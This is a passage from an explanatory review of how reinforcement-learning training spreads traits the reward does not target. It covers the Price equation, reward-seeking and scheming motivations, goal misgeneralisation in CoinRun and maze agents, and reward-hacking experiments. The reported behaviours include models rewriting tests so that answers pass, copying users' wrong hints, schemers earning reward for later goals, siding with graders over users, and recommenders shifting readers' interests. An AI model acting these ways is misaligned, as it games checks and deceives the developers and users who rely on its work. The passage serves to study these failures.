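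Adam behaves less predictably than either. Li and colleagues note that under Adam a hack can overtake a correct answer that started ahead of it, which cannot happen under gradient flow when each prompt has its own weights. In ten runs with Adam where all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the final hacked share ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. The runs differed in starting weights and in which wrong answer the verifier accepted. On average the hacked share rose by 3 percentage points. Tripling the step size raised it by 60 points, although both step sizes brought the verifier's reward close to its maximum.

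## How training spreads traits the reward does not ask for

Besides being a hack, an answer can be long, confident or flattering, and training may make these properties more common even though the reward never refers to them. A *trait* is any such tendency that can be measured in a model's answers or internal activity. Animal breeders have long known this effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

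*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the equivalent in language models. It uses the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to show how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

### The Price equation for a training step

Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the trait score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ at training step $t$, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score over the prompts and the model's answers to them. A training step changes the probability of each prompt and answer from $\Pr_t$ to $\Pr_{t+1}$, and the ratio of the two is the *reweighting*,

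$$\omega_t(x,a)=\frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}.$$

Provided the step gives no probability to answers that had none before, $\omega_t$ averages 1 under the old probabilities, because the new ones must sum to 1. To average anything under the new probabilities, we can multiply it by $\omega_t$ and average under the old ones. Writing $\Delta s_t$ for $s_{t+1}-s_t$, we get

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta T_t&=\mathbb E_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}]-\mathbb E_t[s_t]\\&=\mathbb E_t[\omega_t s_t]-\mathbb E_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb E_t[s_t]+\mathbb E_t[\omega_t\Delta s_t]\\&=\operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb E_t[\omega_t\Delta s_t].\end{aligned}$$

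The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when the training step tends to favour answers with more of the trait. The other term, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait score of an answer whose text stays the same. Transmission is zero for a trait of the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. It may not be zero for a trait of the model's internal activity, because the same text can produce different activity after an update.

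Suppose a model has four possible answers to one prompt, and a training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Trait score | Probability before | Reweighting | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 1 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct and plain | 0 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong and flattering | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
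| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Flattery rises from 60 to 64 per cent, although the step treated flattering and plain answers alike. The covariance gives the same figure:

$$(0.40\times1.2+0.20\times0.8)-1\times0.60=0.04.$$

The trait could instead be the strength of some internal signal. If the step also raised that signal by 0.1 on the correct and flattering answer, transmission would add $0.48\times0.1=0.048$.

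The selection term depends directly on how the algorithm reweights answers and only indirectly on the reward, so the choice of algorithm can affect it. The step in the table multiplied all correct answers by the same factor, but a softmax policy gradient multiplies the more common ones by a larger factor. Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same order as in the table. Three quarters of both the correct and the wrong answers are then flattering, so flattery is uncorrelated with reward. A single softmax update with a step size of 1 still raises the share of flattering answers from 75.0 to 76.0 per cent.

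We can also apply the equation to the hacked share $h$, by considering only the rewarded answers to a prompt and scoring hacks as 1 and honest answers as 0. The change is then

$$\Delta h=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{rewarded}}(\omega,s)}{\mathbb E_{\text{rewarded}}[\omega]}.$$

When hacks and honest answers earn the same, this covariance must come from the algorithm, including the effects of shared weights and chance.

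The Price equation holds for any update, so a training run can't disprove it the way it could disprove a theory. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the model from after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes in a trait, rather than to forecast them.

The researchers illustrated this with a simulation of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each answer. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward, like the foxes' ears. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, while the reward followed the same course in every case.

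### Following a user's wrong hints

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters. The model answered four-option multiple-choice questions such as "What is (36+22)×6?" The prompt also included a guess from the user, such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer agreed with the user.

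Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and added a condition with no hints. They trained three seeds in each condition, for 18 runs in all. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used eight answers to each of 16 new questions. Within a seed, every condition had the same questions in the same order.

To measure how far hints influenced the model, the researchers asked it 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They then calculated how much more often it chose a given wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another. The difference is 1 for a model that always copies the hint and 0 for one that ignores hints, even if it tends to choose option B.

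The table compares the results with the reward a model would earn by always copying the hint. Guessing at random earns 25 per cent, and solving every question earns 100 per cent.

| Hints that are right | Reward for copying | Compared with guessing | Compared with solving everything | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −15 points | −90 points | Near zero |
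| 25% | 25% | 0 | −75 points | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | +25 points | −50 points | The model follows almost every one |
| 75% | 75% | +50 points | −25 points | The model follows almost every one |
| 90% | 90% | +65 points | −10 points | The model follows almost every one |

Copying always scores lower than solving every problem, but the model probably could not have learned to do all the arithmetic. Replies were limited to 16 tokens, or word fragments, which left almost no room for working. The wrong options were within 20 of the right answer, so a rough estimate would often not be enough to identify the right one.

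If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right without help, copying every hint earns more reward than ignoring them all when the share of correct hints is above $a$. The models copied when 50 per cent of the hints were correct but not when 25 per cent were, as we would expect if $a$ lay between those values. Copying therefore probably increased the reward of the models that did it. We can check this against the accuracy of the models trained without hints. If they end above 50 per cent, at least the models trained with half the hints correct got less reward than they could have.

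Copying almost every hint may still have gone further than the reward required. Suppose the model can reliably solve 30 per cent of the questions and knows which ones they are. With hints that are right half the time, it could solve those and copy the rest, earning

$$0.30+0.70\times0.50=0.65,$$

compared with 0.50 for copying everything. The reward would then explain copying on the 70 per cent it can't solve, but something else would have to explain copying on the other 30.

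The runs with 10 per cent accuracy suggest that the models did not use all the information in the hints. A hint that is usually wrong is still useful because it marks one option as unlikely. A model that could only guess would score 30 per cent by choosing among the other three options, against 25 per cent by ignoring the hint. Avoiding the hinted option in this way would give a hint influence of about −0.33, but the measured influence ended near zero. The five-point advantage may be too small for the models to learn this strategy in 100 updates.

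When the hint is right 25 per cent of the time, copying it does as well as guessing, because the hinted option is no more likely to be right than any other. The models did not come to copy more during training. This is weak evidence that training doesn't turn every available shortcut into a habit, although the test would have been better if the models had begun with a strong tendency to copy.

The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over seeds. The Price equation is an identity, so this mainly shows that about a thousand sampled answers per update are enough to estimate the covariance. The more important result is how much the models' behaviour varied with the accuracy of the hints. The optimizer, starting model and questions were the same throughout, so under the two-way test the experiment shows the effect of the environment, which counts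 as part of the objective.

Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking because the reward need not target a hitchhiking trait. Copying hints seems to belong in both categories. Copying a correct hint earns the reward, whereas the fox breeder did not consider floppy ears part of tameness. The covariance is positive in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. The effect depends heavily on how the penalty defines the trait. When 90 per cent of hints are right, a model that solves every question also agrees with 90 per cent of the hints, so a penalty of $\lambda$ for each agreement would reduce its reward nearly as much as that of a model that copies every hint. A penalty for changing an answer when the hint changes would single out copying, but it requires asking each question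 more than once.

### Traits in a model's internal activity

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that people could not detect by reading the answers. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates, again rewarding only correct answers. To find traits, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose 15 features: five that were strongest in correct answers before training, five that were strongest in wrong ones, and five that had almost no correlation with correctness.

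In one set of runs, researchers updated only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same features and transmission was zero. Features associated with correct answers generally rose, and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training therefore helped predict the direction of its change but not how long the change would last.

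When the researchers updated every layer, the average size of transmission was 55 per cent of the observed change for features associated with correct answers and 2 per cent for those associated with wrong answers. One feature fell during the first three updates even though selection favoured it. In the first run, selection raised it by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.14. The other two runs had the same pattern, and the researchers confirmed it by measuring selection and transmission directly on new answers.

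This could be a problem for anyone who monitors training through an internal signal of an undesirable trait. The signal may weaken because the model writes fewer answers with the trait, or because it now represents the trait differently. Only the first would be an improvement. Scoring the same texts before and after an update would distinguish the two.

### When several motives earn the same reward

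Reward-seeking can also be one of these traits. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, rather than on what users or developers want. In training, it may give the same answers as a model without this motive, so the two can earn the same reward, like the two motives in Geodesic's simulation.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a general account of such ties in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a *cognitive pattern* as a computation within a model that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to highly rewarded actions. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that the behaviour it causes gives it more influence over the finished model. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will bring about a particular result. They use the term to describe behaviour, without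 assuming feelings or any particular internal mechanism.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation can be equally and maximally fit:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected with keeping its influence over the model's behaviour.
- A *schemer*, as in Carlsmith's report, earns reward as a means to something it wants after training.
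- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, for instance to pass tests when there are tests and to please the reward model when there is one, which together earn as much as the other two.

These three kinds of motivation earn the same reward as one another, but the developers' intended motive usually earns less if the reward has flaws, because gaming those flaws earns extra reward. For example, an agent that cares only about passing correct tests gives up the points for passing erroneous ones.

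Fitness doesn't determine which of several equally fit motives a model ends up with, so Mallen and Shlegeris add what they call implicit priors. These include the habits a model acquires in pretraining and any bias of training towards simple or fast computation. A bias towards simplicity might favour one general motive over many special ones, while a bias towards speed might do the opposite, because an agent that just passes the tests doesn't have to work out why passing them would be useful. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect training to stop well short of maximum fitness. Current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

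These priors are part of the algorithm in the broad sense. Exploration also matters because, according to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, it determines which motivations the reward is ever applied to.

Reward-seeking is one of several kinds of fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, and that other kinds of fitness-seeking are plausible for the same reasons. Developers could tell some of these kinds apart by openly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, but a model that wanted to keep its influence would refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to train the tendency away.

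### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, offers a mathematical toy model of when reward-seeking spreads. Suppose we can classify each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not. Let $p$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $u$ the average reward of such attempts, and $v$ the average reward of the rest. The average reward is then

$$J=p\,u+(1-p)\,v.$$

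The post calls $v$ the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not work in others. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the log odds of each. With exact gradients and equal learning rates, the log odds of reward-seeking and of the local skill rise at the rates

$$\text{reward-seeking: } p(1-p)(u-v),\qquad \text{local skill: } (1-p)\,v(1-v).$$

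Suppose a model seeks reward in 1 per cent of attempts, with $u=0.8$ and $v=0.4$. In a single environment the rates are

$$0.01\times0.99\times0.4\approx0.004,\qquad 0.99\times0.4\times0.6\approx0.238.$$

Reward-seeking at first gets twice as much reward as the local skill, but the local skill improves 60 times as fast because the model uses it in 99 of 100 attempts. The local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and reward-seeking loses its advantage.

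Now train the model on many similar environments. Assume that a tendency to seek reward in one carries over completely to the others, but that local skills do not carry over at all. With $N$ environments, reward-seeking grows $N$ times as fast relative to each local skill. If $u$ stays at 0.8, the equations give the following results:

| Number of environments | Reward-seeking at the start | What happens |
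|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Local skill catches up almost at once, and reward-seeking stays near 1% |
| 50 | 1% | Local skills catch up when reward-seeking has reached about 3% |
| 100 | 1% | Reward-seeking passes 50% while local skills are still at about 0.6 |

If reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent before the local skills catch up when there are more than about 73 environments. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to about 714, so a habit ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* describes the same pattern in fuller versions of the model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

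Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking even if the total compute stays the same. If developers split that compute evenly among 100 environments, the skills specific to each one get a hundredth of the training, while all of the training reinforces the shared tendency to seek reward.

Reward-seeking grows in this model only if it helps, so when $u=v$ its growth rate is zero however many environments there are. If reward-seeking and the alternative both eventually earn the maximum reward, the final amount of reward-seeking depends on which skill the model learned faster. The final scores alone would not show why the model had come to seek reward.

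The post acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Real attempts don't divide neatly into those that seek reward and those that don't, and reward-seeking probably draws on the same local skills it competes with. Other traits can also carry over between environments. Arithmetic does, and a sincere habit of doing what the user asked might too, in which case it would also benefit from a variety of environments.

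Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this idea into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. While the Price equation adds up everything that made a trait more common, the framework is meant to identify and measure the separate training pressures responsible, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They predict that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

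If that prediction is right, a common remedy for gaming has a drawback. Developers add environments partly so that a model can't rely on tricks that work in only one, but this variety would also select for a motive to seek whatever the grader rewards in each new environment.

### The case against expecting reward-seekers

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives reasons to doubt that training produces reward-seekers by default. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to an action, like a chisel carving habits into the model. It does not become the model's goal merely because the training algorithm is designed to increase it. A robot that earns reward for collecting trash might acquire a rule such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". This rule does not refer to reward, and if the robot never thought about reward while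 picking up trash, training has no such thought to strengthen.

The equations support part of this. In the Price equation, a trait that no answer has cannot spread, and in the toy model $p$ can't grow from zero. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow for Turner's view, since they count a collection of habits that each work in some context as a maximally fit kludge, but they doubt it would stay very fragmented. In a new environment where none of the old habits helps, a model that can work out what would score well will earn more reward by acting on that knowledge, and training will strengthen the tendency to do so. They concede that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one habit for each might be enough.

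High scores don't favor either view, because both predict them. The same is true of the finding that Soubki's models followed wrong hints. A model with a simple habit of copying hints would follow them, and so would a reward-seeker that had learned to expect hints to be right.

We could test whether a model copies hints out of habit or to get reward by changing its beliefs about the grader without giving it any further reward. For example, we could take a model trained with hints that were right 90 per cent of the time and convince it that the grader now marks every hinted option wrong. A model that copies out of habit should continue until new rewards weaken the habit, while a reward-seeker should stop immediately. The reward-seeker should also adjust to beliefs about graders it has never encountered.

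An obedient model might stop copying too if it took the statement about the grader as an instruction. A better test makes the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. Apollo Research and OpenAI ran such a test on versions of o3 and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3.

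A negative result on one model does not refute the argument from variety. By the toy model's equations, Olmo would not become a reward-seeker if it rarely thought about its grader at the start, or if its training covered too few environments. Turner's account is also consistent with a negative result. To test the prediction, researchers would have to train some copies of one model on few environments and others on many, using the same amount of compute, and then give every copy the same conflict between grader and user. If the copies with more varied training sided with the grader more, that would be evidence for selection across environments.

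## Experiments with small agents in games and mazes

In a simple game, researchers can write out the whole reward in a line or two and work out which policies earn the same amount. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that just ran right would earn the same.

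When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Runs with different seeds gave the same result. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. If the agents had got stuck or run into enemies, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score alone can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent still ran to the right past coins it missed, and it may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

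### How many levels it takes to break the tie

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere in a level.

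Very little reward was at stake. If an agent that runs right gets 59 per cent of randomly placed coins, then with 2 per cent of levels randomized it loses at most

$$0.02\times(1-0.59)\approx0.008,$$

or less than 1 per cent of the total. Training can evidently respond to a small difference in reward, at least in this game.

Langosco's team tested no shares between 0 and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three maze games. In one, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a game with keys and chests. In the third game, where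 the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough, and slightly smaller shares were enough with much longer training.

In these mixed levels the two goals no longer tie, because the wrong one earns less, but training can still produce it if the difference is small. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of levels. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$, so a run that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score may end with the wrong goal whenever $\alpha\le\epsilon$. This theorem shows only that this can happen, but in the experiments ordinary training often led to it.

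Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing levels according to *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so training on high-regret levels gives it more practice where the two goals conflict. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method, which knew the best possible score for each level, worked in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels. But when it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

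Regret-based training changes the mix of levels, so the two-way test counts it as a change to the objective. It also depends on correct rewards in the levels it selects. If a verifier gives full reward for a hack, the hack's regret is zero, so the method would not select the tasks where the hack occurs.

### A broken tie that is not gaming

In the original CoinRun experiment, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not have made agents learn one instead of the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation because agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. That leaves an inductive bias in the training procedure. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute may be easier because it depends on simpler features, as simplicity bias would predict,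 or because it gives more frequent feedback.

Their game with keys and chests may be an example of the second. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

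The bias can lead to different substitutes even within a single agent. Langosco's agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method that trains a second output alongside the policy to estimate how much reward lies ahead. In CoinRun this estimate was highest at the wall where levels end, and seeing a coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the agents kept running right all 114 times they reached it, moving away from the place with the highest estimate. The policy had come to depend on direction and the estimate on the wall, even though they shared most of the network and learned from the same levels.

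The experiments can't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the architecture, because every agent used PPO, Adam and the same kind of network. In CoinRun, the researchers varied only the training levels.

Running past the coin is not gaming, because the agent collected the coin as intended during training and scored badly when it ran past the coin in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish misspecified rewards, which give unintended behaviour a high score, from misgeneralised goals, which lead the agent to a low score. CoinRun is evidence about how training chooses among equally good policies, but not about how often that choice results in gaming. If a bug had also awarded 10 points for touching the end wall, the same bias towards running right would have produced gaming.

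### Agents with different training histories

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied similar ties with many more agents. Each agent sees a picture of a small maze that contains an object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earns 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.1. The object stays the same throughout a stage of training, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to approach anything red, anything cross-shaped or any object at all.

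The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on each of eight red or black objects, which produced another 96. To test these 108 agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. They added a new colour and two new shapes for the tests, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

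The agents' choices were largely consistent, although nothing in the reward required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

Under this formula, an agent that prefers A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one should prefer A to C by six to one. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the preferred object in the rest, and were correct 89.73 per cent of the time. That figure excludes pairs with only a slight preference and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second object that earned nothing.

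Shape generally affected the choices more than colour did, but the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of convolutional networks, a standard type for images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco's agents also used convolutional networks but preferred colour. After training to reach a yellow diagonal line, one of those agents chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The two studies differed in network design, object size and the particular shapes used, so we can't tell which difference reversed the preference.

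Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The first agent saw no blue objects or diamonds in the second stage, so nothing in that stage trained it to unlearn these preferences.

The order of training mattered when the two objects shared a feature. An agent that has learned to approach a red diamond already tends to approach a red cross because of its colour, so it has little reward to gain by learning about the cross shape. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both values until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all feature values start at 0, have the same learning rate and do not affect one another, and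 the fixed level is 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When training on the red cross begins in the second row, red already has a value of 0.5. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so red and cross each gain 0.25. If the first object were a blue diamond, which has no feature in common with the red cross, each feature would end at 0.5 in either order. In the real agents too, order had strong effects only when the objects shared a feature.

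Overall, the order of the training stages explained only a small part of the differences between agents. The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151, and a version that ignored order did almost as well, at 0.153. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204, and guessing had an error of 0.368. Knowing which objects an agent has trained on therefore helps much more in predicting its choices than knowing which came first.

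These results are the first half of the two-way test. Agents trained on the same second object had the same reward and the same algorithm in the narrow sense but different starting weights, and they made different choices in new mazes. Each training history had only one seed, so chance could explain some of the difference between any two agents, but it is unlikely to explain patterns across dozens of agents. As in CoinRun, the differences concern the agents' goals in new surroundings, not gaming of the reward.

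### Changing the algorithm

Few experiments with small agents compare algorithms under the same reward. In the largest comparison, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 episodes (single attempts at a task) from five algorithms in 15 environments. They classed 28.9 per cent of episodes from the algorithm A3C as reward hacking, compared with 19.3 per cent from SAC. They attribute the difference to A3C's more aggressive exploration.

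There are several reasons to doubt that explanation. The rates pool environments with different rewards, and the environment seems to matter more than the algorithm. The rate was 31.2 per cent in Atari games and 18.4 per cent in simulated robots. The comparison also doesn't match algorithms by score, so an algorithm may have a low rate only because it learned less. Ten seeds for each combination gave 750 runs, with only about 20 episodes taken from each. Shihab and colleagues found that hacking usually began between episodes 200 and 800, so the measured rate would depend on which episodes they sampled.

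Another problem is that for 13,091 of the episodes, the only evidence of hacking came from the researchers' own automatic detectors, which they acknowledge is circular. One detector flags unusual sequences of actions, which an algorithm that explores more would produce even without hacking. Experts labelled the other 2,156 episodes and found a similar gap, 26.4 per cent against 17.8, so the detectors probably don't explain the whole gap. The study's one controlled experiment varied the reward, not the algorithm. The ranking comes from the first version of the paper. A January 2026 revision has a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, and its abstract introduces a new method for detecting gaming.

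A much smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the algorithm matters. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender is supposed to predict what its readers will click on, but it could also score well by making their interests more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. They designed a simple "unit test" to find out which algorithms respond to an incentive to change their inputs.

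The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want an agent that considers only the immediate reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperating means that it has started to give up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

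The researchers first used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, set to count only the immediate reward. They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the learning rates. It ranks the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval, so adding the loop does not change the reward.

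| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Almost always passed |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often failed with large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE as the outer loop | Failed only when the interval was longer than one step |
| Q-learning alone | Failed in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen start, and otherwise passed |

The second REINFORCE loop maximized the total reward over an interval, so it arguably changed the objective by making later rewards count. That doesn't explain why population-based training failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because successive moves are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5, and the outer loop therefore copies the cooperator.

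Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, can make a similar mistake without an outer loop. The agent usually repeats its previous move, so its estimate for each move comes mostly from steps that followed the same move. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting. But the mistake appeared only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its first state to "cooperated".

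A supervised-learning test had similar results. The learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increased the immediate error but made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use this strategy, while those trained with population-based training often did.

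These experiments show that changing the algorithm can lead to unintended behaviour under the same reward. But the two policies are not equally good, because the unintended one earns more reward over time. The plain learner behaves as intended because it fails to pursue the extra reward, much as Krakovna and colleagues' poorer algorithm misses an exploit. Algorithms can also differ in what they maximize when something overrides an agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proved that some standard algorithms ignore the override, while others learn to avoid it if it lowers their reward.

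Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy it. In most conditions, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the plain learners, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of one step. None of the Q-learning runs failed with swapping.

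Context swapping did not work as a remedy in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. Better predictions explain only part of this, because once accuracy passed 60 per cent, readers changed more with population-based training than without it at the same accuracy. Context swapping made little difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the simulation develop different groups of readers, so what works for a learner in one copy may not work in the next.

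## Language-model experiments that keep the reward and change the training

Researchers can't list every policy a language model could learn, but they can hold the reward fixed, change one part of the training and count how often the model games the reward. *Countdown-Code* describes a task built for this. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It replies with edited versions of two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It can pass by writing a correct expression, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. Apart from a basic reward for format, training rewards only passing the test. The researchers separately check every answer against the original puzzle.

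### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

They first trained eight Qwen and Llama models on this task with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The reward and the update rule were the same for all eight, so the difference came mostly from the models themselves. (The larger ones trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.)

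The researchers then returned to the models that had not hacked and trained them to imitate example solutions before reinforcement learning. The solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. As many developers do, the researchers kept every solution that passed the test. That left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2 per cent (fewer than 200) were hacks.

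After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate of some of them within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80 to 90 per cent during training, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

A further run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that the hacks in the examples caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of the puzzles. With the hacks left in, 85 per cent of the trained model's answers were hacks when it sampled normally, and 96 per cent when it always chose the most likely next word.

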